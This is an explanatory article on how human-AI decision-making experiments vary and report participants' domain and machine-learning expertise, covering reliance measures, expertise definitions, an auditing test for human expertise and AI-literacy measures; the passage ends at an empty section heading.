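# Participant expertise in human-AI decision-making experiments: how to vary it and report it

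## Experiments on AI-assisted decisions and the people who take part in them

Human-AI decision-making is the study of how people make decisions with advice from an artificial-intelligence (AI) system. The system might predict that a scan shows a tumour or that a borrower will default, and a doctor or loan officer then decides whether to follow the prediction. Hospitals, banks and courts often keep a person in charge because mistakes there do lasting harm. The quality of the decisions then depends on both the system's accuracy and how that person uses its advice. To study this, researchers run experiments in which they give participants a series of cases, show them an AI system's advice and record their decisions.

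Participants differ in domain expertise and machine-learning (ML) expertise, and either could change an experiment's result. Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in the subject of the decision, such as reading X-rays or judging loan applications. ML expertise is knowledge of how engineers build AI models, how the models behave and fail, or how to use them. A radiologist can compare a doubtful AI suggestion with thousands of earlier scans, but someone hired online for twenty minutes has no such experience. The results of an experiment with only online workers may therefore not hold in a radiology department.

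### One experiment, step by step

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They hired them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. After a question to check attention (what colour is grass?) and two practice reviews with feedback, each participant judged 16 reviews. Every review went through the same steps:

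1. The participant read the review with no AI advice on the screen, marked it as genuine or fake, and rated their confidence.
2. The AI system's prediction appeared, for example that the review was fake.
3. The participant kept or changed the answer and rated their confidence again.

The experiment tested the effect of showing an explanation alongside the prediction. Half of the participants saw only the prediction, while the other half also saw an explanation, which highlighted in colour the words that had counted most towards the prediction. Participants earned €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision, and they got no feedback during the 16 reviews.

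The AI model could classify 86% of reviews correctly, but the researchers picked reviews so that its advice was right on only half of them, because wrong advice would otherwise have been too rare to study. On their own, participants did little better than chance. Their first answers were right 55.5% of the time in the group without highlights and 53.9% in the group with them. After the advice, accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points to 53.9% without highlights and rose by 2.5 points to 56.3% with them. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but people with advice were still not significantly more accurate than people without it.

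Researchers call this setup a judge-advisor system, a term from older research on advice between humans. The "judge" is the person who makes the final decision. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used the same steps in *More Isn't Always Better* to test whether one, three or five AI advisers serve people best. Other experiments compare people who get AI advice with a separate group who get none.

A few experiments don't ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) showed 240 participants a used-car listing and the AI advice together, and asked them only once whether the price was reasonable. This design is quicker and closer to how many people encounter AI advice outside the laboratory, but it doesn't record what participants would have answered without the advice.

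### How researchers count reliance

Reliance means acting on AI advice. It is a behaviour, unlike trust. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a client can distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, although *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) warns that the literature does not define the term well. Unassisted accuracy is how often a participant is right without AI, as measured by their first answers.

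The ten invented cases below show how the counting works for one participant in a task with two possible answers.

| Case | First answer | AI advice | Final answer | If every case counts | If only disagreements count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | appropriate | left out |
| 2 | right | right | right | appropriate | left out |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | under-reliance | left out |
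| 4 | wrong | right | right | appropriate | appropriate |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | appropriate | appropriate |
| 6 | wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | under-reliance |
| 7 | right | wrong | right | appropriate | appropriate |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | over-reliance |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | left out |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | left out |

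This participant's unassisted accuracy is 50% (cases 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8). The advice and the final answers are each right in six cases. If every case counts, the participant over-relied in two of the four cases with wrong advice and under-relied in two of the six with correct advice. Appropriate reliance is then six out of ten, the same as the accuracy of the final answers. The two are always equal when there are two options, and Mishra and colleagues use both terms for the same number.

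Case 9 is the awkward one. The participant already held the wrong answer before the advice arrived, so it is hard to say that the advice misled anyone. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two ratios from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the participant ended up right. Here that is cases 4 and 5 out of 4, 5 and 6, or 67%.
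- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the participant stayed right. Here that is case 7 out of 7 and 8, or 50%.

Researchers have not settled on one method. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten counted every case, ten used the two ratios and two took a third approach. Many experiments also report cruder figures that do not depend on whether the advice was correct. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas for these. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice (six of ten in the table), and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the AI's answer (three of five).

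The choice of measure can reverse the interpretation of a result. In the used-car experiment, the share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% among participants who saw a bare verdict to 66.9% among those who saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, all with explanations. The second group mostly just agreed with the AI more often. They accepted more of the correct advice (77.4%, compared with 67.8%) but, if anything, rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%, compared with 43.8%). Agreeing more often produced more correct decisions because the advice was right in 75% of cases, and accepting all of it would have raised the share of correct decisions to 75%.

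In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no highlights stuck to their first answer about equally often whether the AI's conflicting advice was right or wrong. Their relative self-reliance was 71.9%, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was only 29.6%, so they also kept their own answer in about 70% of the disagreements where the advice was correct. With highlights, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9% and relative self-reliance hardly changed, so those participants did distinguish slightly between right and wrong advice. People who can barely do a task themselves have few means of judging advice about it, and a trained fraud investigator might have used the same screens quite differently.

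Expertise also affects how many cases go into a participant's relative AI reliance, which is calculated from cases the participant initially got wrong. Someone who is right nine times in ten without help will start out wrong in only one or two of 16 cases, while a novice will start out wrong in many more.

Researchers can also ask participants how sure they are of their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 disagreements between the AI and 27 participants. The surer participants were of their first answer, the less often they adopted the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58). The sample is small and the analysis was exploratory, but it shows why participants' perceived knowledge matters as well as their actual knowledge.

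### Who takes part

The target population of an experiment is the people its conclusion is meant to apply to. A stand-in is a participant whom researchers test in place of the people who would actually make the decision. Most participants are lay participants, who have no training in the domain, and many of them are online workers. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used lay participants.

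Online samples are cheap, which explains much of this. Mishra and colleagues paid 240 participants £2.50 each for a median of 17 minutes, a total of £600 before the platform's fees. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports paying the same number of participants £8 to £12 an hour. Such samples need filtering, though. The 2026 study dropped 53 of its 293 submissions, 18 for failing comprehension checks and 35 for breaking the rules, in some cases by trying to get the solutions through the website's back end. Running either experiment with 240 radiologists would require recruiting them and getting them released from their shifts.

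Universities can also recruit their own students, who are easy to reach but generally lack professional expertise. Some studies do involve professionals. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025), for instance, is a case study of designers in their workplace.

Online workers differ from professionals in their motives as well as their knowledge. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies that used such workers and warned that payment can replace the stakes of the decision as the main motive. A judge who makes a mistake about a defendant may send the wrong person to jail, but a worker who makes the same mistake in an experiment loses a few cents at most. The review found that researchers usually set the pay by rule of thumb and do not explain how they arrived at it.

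A lay sample can still be appropriate. Tsuchiya and Baba had 348 workers on Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing platform, predict outcomes such as whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Most of these workers probably knew little about Florida's courts, so the experiment would be weak evidence about judges. But the researchers wanted to know whether several AI advisers create pressure to conform, and they chose unfamiliar tasks partly because earlier work suggests that the pressure is stronger on such tasks.

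Mishra and colleagues went further and excluded professional car dealers and appraisers, in case they scored too high for any interface to help them. The only experts involved were three automotive specialists, who set the correct answers. This choice is also defensible, because ordinary buyers often judge used-car prices, and the researchers admitted only people who had bought or evaluated a used car before. These participants belong to the target population for claims about buyers, but they would be poor stand-ins for dealers.

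### The recommendation of Lai and colleagues

The best-known call for more care in this matter is *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of published experiments that Lai, Chen and colleagues posted online in 2021. The conference version followed in 2023 with a new subtitle.

Lai and colleagues argue that experiments on tasks requiring expertise should ideally recruit experts or the intended users. For practical reasons, researchers often recruit lay people from crowdsourcing platforms instead, which makes it unclear whether the results would hold for judges or doctors. Lai and colleagues also find the usual labels, "domain expert" and "lay user", too coarse. The labels leave out AI literacy, the part of ML expertise that lets an ordinary user understand, use and judge AI systems without building them. Even a medical expert may get little from seeing a model's confidence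 score without knowing what it means. The labels also don't distinguish kinds of knowledge within a subject, so Lai and colleagues borrow a framework from Suresh and colleagues that separates formal, instrumental and personal knowledge.

They therefore recommend that researchers evaluate systems with "targeted expertise, or even varied levels of expertise". Testing people with the right expertise is the basic demand, and testing several levels is a more ambitious step to find out how far a result generalises. They also recommend that researchers report participants' expertise carefully, so that readers can interpret the results.

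Lai and colleagues searched the proceedings of seven conferences on human-computer interaction, fairness and language processing from 2018 to 2021, and followed citations to and from the papers they found. This search produced more than 130 papers, of which they kept more than 80. (The figure in their abstract is over 100; Kaur and colleagues counted 81 on the list that the survey team shared.) Lai and colleagues coded each paper for the decision task, the AI model and the assistance it gave, and the measures of success.

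The participants were not one of the three, and the survey gives no count to support its remark that experts are seldom the subjects of study. It also cites no experiment for its premise that people with different expertise behave differently with AI. To test that premise, researchers would have to give the same task and the same advice to people who differ in expertise and compare what they do. The recommendation is a sensible judgement, based on reading many study designs and seeing a gap in them, but it is not evidence that expertise changes results, or of how much or in which direction.

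The 2021 survey also covers an earlier generation of systems. More of its experiments used simple models, such as decision trees and logistic regression, than deep learning, and AI literacy in them often meant being able to read a chart of which factors had influenced the model's output. In the used-car experiment, a large language model, GPT-5.1, gave its advice and reasons in fluent German sentences. Reading these takes no technical training, but knowing when to doubt them is a different skill, and a survey from 2021 could include little evidence about it.

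Varying participants' expertise affects recruitment, so researchers must decide what to vary before the experiment starts. That decision can multiply the number of participants they need, and some experiments have no reason to vary expertise. In every experiment, including one with a single group of students, researchers must decide what to report about expertise, and reporting it well may take only a few extra questionnaire items. Yet of the 121 studies covered by *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), only 57 reported what participants knew about the domain, and only 34 reported what they knew about AI.

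## Domain expertise: what it is and how it is measured

Researchers cannot observe domain expertise directly, so they usually record a job title, years of experience, a test score or the participant's own rating. These measures often disagree. For example, a nurse with thirty years of practice may have mediocre technique, while a newly qualified colleague may have excellent technique but doubt it. The word "experts" in a paper could refer to any of the four measures, and a result that holds for people with long careers may not hold for people with high test scores.

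### Four measures of domain expertise

A credential or job title is the quickest measure of expertise to record. For the chest X-ray experiment in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) emailed hospitals in the United States and Canada and admitted anyone who confirmed that they practised radiology, internal medicine or emergency medicine. A job title identifies people who make such decisions at work, but it groups together people with very different amounts of experience. The 106 radiologists had between six months and 45 years, because doctors still in specialist training counted too. A title also shows only that someone met a profession's entry requirements, and they may still be poor at the particular judgement in the experiment.

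Researchers can ask for years of experience in a single question, and the answer separates trainees from veterans. Some researchers also ask about workload. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, a study of decision support for treating depression, recorded how many years psychiatrists had practised and how many patients with depression or anxiety they saw each week. It grouped the years into bands, which left only eight people in the 11-to-20-year band.

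Years of experience may have little to do with skill. *Measuring Cannulation Skills for Hemodialysis* compared clinicians' experience with an objective score for inserting dialysis needles and found a correlation of 0.01. Some clinicians with less than ten years of experience consistently scored above 0.5, and some with more than thirty consistently scored below 0.25. Studies cited in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* link longer practice with lower quality of care. By contrast, *Diagnostic ability for common skin diseases among general practitioners* found that among 5,745 general practitioners in Shanghai, those with more years of work were more likely to diagnose at least nine of ten skin diseases from pictures. But the reported test statistic corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.03, which is statistically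 significant in a sample that large.

Counting cases may measure expertise better than counting years. *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen* tested 263 doctors in training at Japanese hospitals on five written cases. The quality of their answers rose with the number of patients they had seen, quickly up to 100 to 200 patients and more slowly after that. The study compared different doctors at one moment, so it can't prove that seeing more patients improved their answers. If the pattern is real, the first year of practice matters far more than the eleventh, and an analysis that weights every year equally will miss most of the effect.

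Measured skill on the task is the most direct of the four. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler define expertise partly by superior and reproducible performance, although they note that some researchers rely on peer nominations instead. An experimenter can test participants beforehand or use their unassisted accuracy during the experiment. Both methods require cases with known answers, which are scarce in many fields. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe how researchers who study firefighters work around this by asking firefighters which of their colleagues could have kept a fire from spreading if they had been there.

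A test score can mislead in other ways too. If the cases are easy, good and excellent participants get the same marks, which Gaube and colleagues suspect happened with their radiologists. How expert someone appears also depends on the comparison, since an experienced clinician can beat every novice and still lose to a simple formula. And a test measures only the skills it includes. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain General Models of Expertise*, point out that choosing moves is a fair test of chess skill, but no single task captures skill in music, where one player may sight-read well and another improvise well.

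Researchers use rating scales to measure how skilled people believe they are, and a small intervention can shift the ratings. In *The Devil You Don’t Know*, Hood (2023) asked people to play film executives and decide from invented posters which films to produce. Hardly any had worked in film production. Hood gave each participant a set of tips followed by a short comprehension test, and randomly assigned whether the tips were relevant to the test. Neither set was meant to help them judge posters, but participants who received the relevant tips still rated themselves above the midpoint of the expertise scale.

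Self-ratings can still be informative. In the Japanese study, doctors who rated themselves as more competent gave better answers, even after the analysis adjusted for the number of patients they had seen. Perceived skill can also affect reliance, so it is worth recording separately and labelling as perceived skill.

### How machine-learning papers define an expert

In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) examined which of these meanings researchers use when they build machine-learning systems. They searched dblp, a bibliography of more than six million computer-science publications, for titles containing phrases such as "domain expert" and "non-expert". They excluded books, reviews and papers that did not develop a system, which left 112 publications. They divided these between them, with both coding a tenth, and recorded how each paper defined expertise, when experts took part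 and what the experts did.

A review of 112 papers found no explicit criterion for who counted as an expert or non-expert in 51 of them. For 29 papers, a criterion could not be inferred from the description of the participants either. One paper with no stated definition had "experts in biology" evaluate its system, who were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Other papers were much more precise, specifying board-certified dermatologists or engineers with over ten years of machine maintenance experience.

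Among papers where Díaz and Smith could identify a basis for calling people experts, the most common were profession (31 papers), education or certification (30) and work experience (20). Some papers used more than one. None of their categories is a score on the task. Builders of these systems therefore seem to rely mainly on titles and years of experience, the two weakest indicators of how well someone performs.

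This count has two limits. The title search misses papers that discuss experts only in the text, and most of the experts in the sample labelled data or supplied facts, whereas participants in reliance experiments make decisions with advice. Missing definitions are a problem in both settings, because researchers can't repeat a study with "similar experts" unless they know what qualified the first group as experts.

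### Expertise in a field and expertise in a task

Whether a participant counts as an expert depends on the task and on who else is in the experiment. Hospital doctors often look at chest X-rays at night or at weekends, when no radiologist is available, but they have relatively little formal training in reading images. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues classed their 117 internal and emergency physicians as "non-task experts" and only the radiologists as task experts. In an experiment that compared doctors with online workers, the same emergency physicians would have been the experts.

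In the experiment, radiologists had about 2.2 times the odds of a correct diagnosis, while years of experience made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence about unaided skill because all the advice was correct, the researchers counted agreement with it as a correct diagnosis, and the analysis covered only six cases.

Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and consider it typical of professional life. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and poor at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. The effects of experience can also be uneven. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* tested how often medical students and physicians matched patients by their underlying features. The frequency of these matches correlated with years in practice at 0.39 when the features concerned diagnosis and at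 0.17 when they concerned managing the patient's care. The second correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero. However, the reported p-values imply only about 33 participants, too few to establish that the two correlations differ.

In an experiment, it is usually better to define expertise by the task than by the field. If the AI system advises on whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung, the relevant skill is recognising a collapsed lung, and a medical degree is only a rough indicator of that skill. Field expertise still matters when the decision depends on more than the image, for instance when a doctor has to weigh the finding against the patient's history.

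### When experience produces skill

Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgements were often right, while Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in intuition, including those of professionals. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In their joint account, experience produces skilled intuition only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and people can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

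Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. They could not at first explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular incidents found a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Infected infants showed these cues, and the nurses had seen enough sick infants to learn them. Share prices have no such cues, because if public information reliably predicted a price, the price would already reflect it. A regular environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but their skill shows over a long series of bets.

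Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, asked why some researchers admired experts while others found them incompetent, and concluded that the two groups had studied different kinds of work. Psychologists interested in thinking had mostly studied experts in stable subjects such as physics, while decision researchers had mostly studied people who predict behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. The review found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others.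 It found poor performance in stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

These lists are old, and they grade whole occupations, which are broad categories. Accountants are on the favourable list, yet *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that many tasks in public accounting are unlikely to provide the experience that expert performance requires. The conditions behind the lists are more useful, because a researcher can check for any task how predictable the outcome is and how soon people find out whether they were right.

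Several tasks common in human-AI experiments do badly on that check. Whether a defendant will reoffend or a borrower will default depends on future behaviour, and the outcome is known only months or years later, if at all. Kahneman and Klein give loan approval as an example of a decision that algorithms should take over, because defaults are rare and hard to predict. A loan officer may therefore know a lot about lending and still forecast defaults poorly. Experimenters who recruit loan officers get people with relevant knowledge and working habits, but they have to measure the officers' accuracy rather than assume it.

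### Expertise as information the algorithm lacks

Experts often predict less accurately than formulas. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, which found mechanical prediction better in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in eight. But an expert who is less accurate on average may still have information that the formula lacks. Under the definition in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), people show expertise if their forecasts contain information about the outcome that no algorithm could extract from the data it receives.

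They express this with four symbols. Y is the outcome, X is the data available to the algorithm, U is whatever only the human perceives, and Ŷ is the human's forecast. A human who adds nothing satisfies the hypothesis

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that, for cases with the same X, knowing the forecast gives no further help in predicting the outcome. Evidence against the hypothesis is evidence of expertise.

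An expert's accuracy is separate from whether they have information the algorithm lacks. Suppose the outcome is the sum of X, U and some chance variation. The algorithm uses X precisely but has no access to U. The expert observes both but registers only whether each is high or low, and is inconsistent from day to day. This expert can be much less accurate than the algorithm, yet their forecasts still contain some information about U.

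Alur and colleagues test for this trace as follows:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the mistakes in the human forecasts for these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two human forecasts. Then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and find the share of shuffled versions with fewer mistakes than the real one, using a coin toss to settle each tie.

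If the human used only the recorded data, then which of two cases with identical data got which forecast was a matter of chance, and swapping the forecasts will not reduce accuracy on average. If swapping nearly always reduces accuracy, the human could tell the cases apart using information outside the recorded data.

In this invented example, a doctor decides which of twelve patients to admit to hospital. The patients are grouped in pairs, and the algorithm cannot distinguish between the two patients in each pair.

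| Pair | Did the patients need hospital care? | Doctor's decisions | Mistakes as decided | Mistakes if swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, no | admit, discharge | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | no, yes | discharge, admit | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | yes, no | admit, discharge | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | no, yes | discharge, admit | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | yes, no | admit, admit | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | no, no | admit, discharge | 1 | 1 |

The doctor made two mistakes and was right in ten of twelve cases, or 83%. Swapping changes nothing in pairs 5 and 6, because either the decisions or the outcomes are the same. In each of the other four pairs, a swap adds two mistakes. On average the coin swaps half of these pairs, so the average number of mistakes rises from two to six and accuracy falls to 50%. The four coin flips can land in 16 ways, and only the one with no swaps matches the doctor's real record. Since a tie counts as half, the p-value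 is 1/32, or about 3%. A doctor without extra information would rarely do this well by luck.

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for findings such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. A decision counted as right if the physician admitted a patient who went on to have an adverse outcome (urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death or readmission within 30 days) or discharged one who did not. Physicians were right in 55% of cases, while a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right in 60%. The rule admitted 98% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, and physicians admitted 99%.

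The physicians still passed the test. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine inputs to the score, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in two (p < 0.001). It would have made no difference in the other 956, partly because physicians admitted 86% of patients and so often made the same decision for both. One plausible source of the physicians' extra information is medication. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, and doctors can ask about them, but the score leaves them out.

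As that example also shows, the definition doesn't separate skill from access to information. A receptionist who knew about the blood thinners could add information too, and the doctors' advantage might shrink if the algorithm's data included medication. Alur and colleagues also acknowledge that a decision to admit may itself affect what happens next, for instance by making urgent treatment more likely. In these hospitals a different specialist usually decided on that treatment, and the researchers counted readmissions among discharged patients, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

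Laboratory experiments raise a different difficulty. In the hotel-review experiment, people and the AI system judged the same text, so people had little private information to add. For such experiments, Alur and colleagues allow a narrower version of the test, in which the researcher pairs cases that received the same prediction from one particular algorithm. With hotel reviews, the researcher would pair texts that the model rated equally likely to be fake. People who passed would have noticed something this model missed, though a better model might find it.

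A follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), grouped cases that an algorithm cannot distinguish from one another and used the groups to decide where to include human judgement. Algorithms often beat people on average, but human judgement improved predictions for some cases, which the method could identify in advance.

### Three hard cases

A judge who has ruled on bail for twenty-five years without learning how the released defendants behaved is an expert by title and years of experience. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, however, there is little reason to expect the judge to be skilled at predicting who will reoffend, and long practice without correction may have produced confidence instead. The same judge may be excellent at ruling on evidence or running a trial. *Expertise of Court Judges* (Shanteau and Dalgleish, 2010) accordingly argues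 for assessing experts by the specific tasks they carry out. Applying the swapping test to ordinary court records would not settle whether the judge predicts reoffending well, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Even if their forecasts are poor, such judges belong in an experiment whose conclusions are meant to apply to them.

A patient who has lived with a rare disease for twenty years has no medical credential, and most studies would class them as a lay participant. Yet they may have had thousands of chances to notice what comes before a flare-up and to find out within days whether they were right. If the disease follows a regular pattern, those are good conditions for learning. They also know about symptoms that nobody entered in a record, which is the kind of information Alur and colleagues look for. Díaz and Smith describe a comparable case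 in which community members labelled posts on Twitter and recognised details about gangs that trained social-work students had missed. The patient's skill is narrow, however. It covers their own illness and perhaps the experience of others who have it, and it gives them no special ability to read a scan. (In the framework that Lai and colleagues borrowed, this is personal knowledge.)

Suppose a medical student scores 85% on a test of 20 X-rays while specialists average 80%. Luck could easily explain this, since a student whose true accuracy is 70% has about an 11% chance of getting at least 17 of 20 right. The researcher should test high scorers again on new cases. A student who repeats the result is an expert at reading that kind of X-ray, whatever their title or years of experience. They may still be a poor stand-in for a specialist in a study of how hospitals use AI, because they have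 never had to sign a report or answer for a missed tumour.

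## Machine-learning expertise and AI literacy: what they are and what they change

Two radiologists may read X-rays equally well but differ in ML expertise, for example if only one has trained an image classifier. That difference may affect how well they use AI advice. Like domain expertise, ML expertise is a broad label that covers at least four abilities, and people often have only some of them.

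### Four abilities under one label

| Ability | What it involves | Someone who might have it and lack the others |
|---|---|---|
| Building models | Choosing data, training a model and testing it | A new graduate who has never seen a hospital's software |
| Reading outputs and explanations | Knowing what a confidence score or a chart of influential factors means | An auditor who reviews credit models but cannot program |
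| Knowing how such systems fail | Expecting invented references, or poor results for groups missing from the training data | A librarian who has searched for many references that turned out not to exist |
| Practice with one tool | Knowing where that tool tends to be right and wrong | A radiographer who has noticed that the department's software mistakes old fractures for new ones |

People who build models can still misread explanations of them. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), cites research in which data scientists placed too much trust in SHAP, a method that gives each factor a number for its contribution to a prediction. Technical training does seem to change what people notice, though. In a workplace study that the paper also cites, business analysts treated a model's accuracy score as an overall grade, whereas data scientists looked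 for the types of error behind it, such as false alarms and misses.

People can understand how a system fails without knowing how to program. Ehsan and colleagues imagine a loan officer in South Asia who learns that the bank's AI system was trained on North American data. If the system rejects a wealthy farmer whose income comes from sources that are rare in those data, the officer has a good reason to override it. A skilled programmer who didn't know where the data came from would not have that reason.

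AI literacy covers the three abilities that don't involve building models. Long and Magerko defined the term concretely in 2020, and Ehsan and colleagues summarise their definition as a set of core competencies for understanding and using AI. This definition suggests testing what people can do, but many experiments instead ask people how much they think they know or how often they use AI.

### Self-ratings, frequency questions and quizzes

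Self-ratings are quick to collect, but they can be nearly unrelated to performance. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), 149 online participants reviewed internet comments that an AI model had marked as toxic or harmless, with the most influential words highlighted. They then rated how well they understood the system, from 1 to 5, and answered 12 questions about it. The correlation between the rating and the test score was practically zero (0.014). The rating was a single question about one system, so this result can't be generalized to every AI-literacy scale.

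*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' self-reports about generative AI predicted neither how they managed their use of a large language model during a science task nor how well they did the task. A workshop on AI literacy had clearer effects on their behaviour than on their self-reports. Researchers relying on self-reports alone might have concluded that the workshop did very little.

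Participants can misunderstand questions about how often they use a tool, even though these questions look more factual. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 59.4% of the 128 participants recruited through Prolific reported using explanation tools at least weekly. Explanation tools such as SHAP are mostly made for data scientists, so this share is surprisingly high for a general online sample. Some participants may have counted times they asked a chatbot to explain something.

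Quizzes avoid both problems but have to be the right difficulty. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked two questions about AI, and only 25 of 9,016 people got both fully right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave a two-question quiz to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, and 33 got both fully right. A quiz this short and hard can identify a few knowledgeable people, but it does little to distinguish among everyone else.

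Both teams combined the quiz with other questions in an "AI background" index that runs from 0 to 1. Familiarity measures where people have heard or read about AI. Experience measures whether they have programmed and whether they have used certain applications and recognised them as AI. In the 2023 paper the quiz counted for one fifth of the index and the other two parts for two fifths each. The 2026 paper gave all three equal weight (and added people's field of study to the experience questions). Two invented participants show how much this matters:

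| Participant | Quiz | Familiarity | Experience | Index with 2023 weights | Index with 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

With the earlier weights, person A, who knows the answers but has heard little about AI, gets the same score as person B, who has heard a good deal about AI but knows none of the answers. With the later weights, A scores much higher. An effect of "AI background" could therefore come from knowledge, exposure or use, and researchers have to analyse the parts separately to find out which.

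### What AI students saw in unlabelled numbers

Ehsan and colleagues compared two groups with very different AI backgrounds. One was 96 undergraduates taking an AI course at a large American university. They had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The other was 83 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All were adults aged 25 or younger, and the groups did not differ detectably in age or education.

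Everyone had to pass a screener with three parts:

1. A knowledge test on computer science and AI, which the researchers wrote with the course's teaching staff.
2. Self-ratings of knowledge of programming and of AI, each on a five-point scale.
3. A question about whether they had ever taken an AI class.

The students had to score at least 4 out of 5 on the test and rate their AI knowledge at 3 or higher. The online participants had to choose "no knowledge" for both programming and AI, and could never have taken an AI class. The test made entry to the AI group stricter than a self-rating alone would have, because confident students still had to pass it.

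Participants then imagined that they were explorers trapped on another planet, waiting for robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos in which three robots succeeded and failed. All three robots used the same algorithm and made identical moves, and only their running commentary differed:

- Robot A gave reasons for its moves in ordinary English.
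- Robot B announced each move without a reason, for example "I will move right".
- Robot C displayed bare numbers. These were the algorithm's estimates of how much reward each possible move would bring, but nobody told the participants this, or which number belonged to which move.

After watching the videos, participants ranked the robots on five measures: how understandable, intelligent and friendly each one was, how much confidence they had in it, and how willing they were to give it a second chance. They also explained each ranking in writing.

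Robot A ranked highest overall, and the two groups did not differ detectably in how they ranked it. They did differ on the other two robots. The AI students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were 2.15 times the online group's, while the online group's odds of ranking the announcing robot higher were about twice the students'. The gap was widest for understandability, where the students' odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher were nearly nine times the online group's.

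The students still preferred Robot A's reasons to the numbers on all five qualities. They found the numbers less understandable and less friendly than the plain announcements, but more intelligent. They had no clear preference between the two on confidence and second chances. The online group preferred the announcements to the numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they had no detectable preference among the three robots.

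The written answers help explain why students credited a robot they could not follow with more intelligence. Many took the numbers as a sign of a working algorithm and believed they could use them to find faults. A few guessed roughly what the numbers were. But students could at most tell from the numbers which move the algorithm rated highest, not why, and even that was hard without labels. Some online participants instead took their inability to understand the numbers as evidence of a higher intelligence. The course seems to have given students a more technical reason to be impressed, without making them more cautious.

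The experiment measured perceptions. Participants never had to act on a robot's advice, so the results cannot show whether the students would have over-relied on it. The researchers could not assign an AI background at random, so the groups may have differed in their use of technology as well as their coursework. The students were also near the start of their training, and an engineer with ten years of practice might have learned to distrust numbers without labels.

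### AI background and following advice

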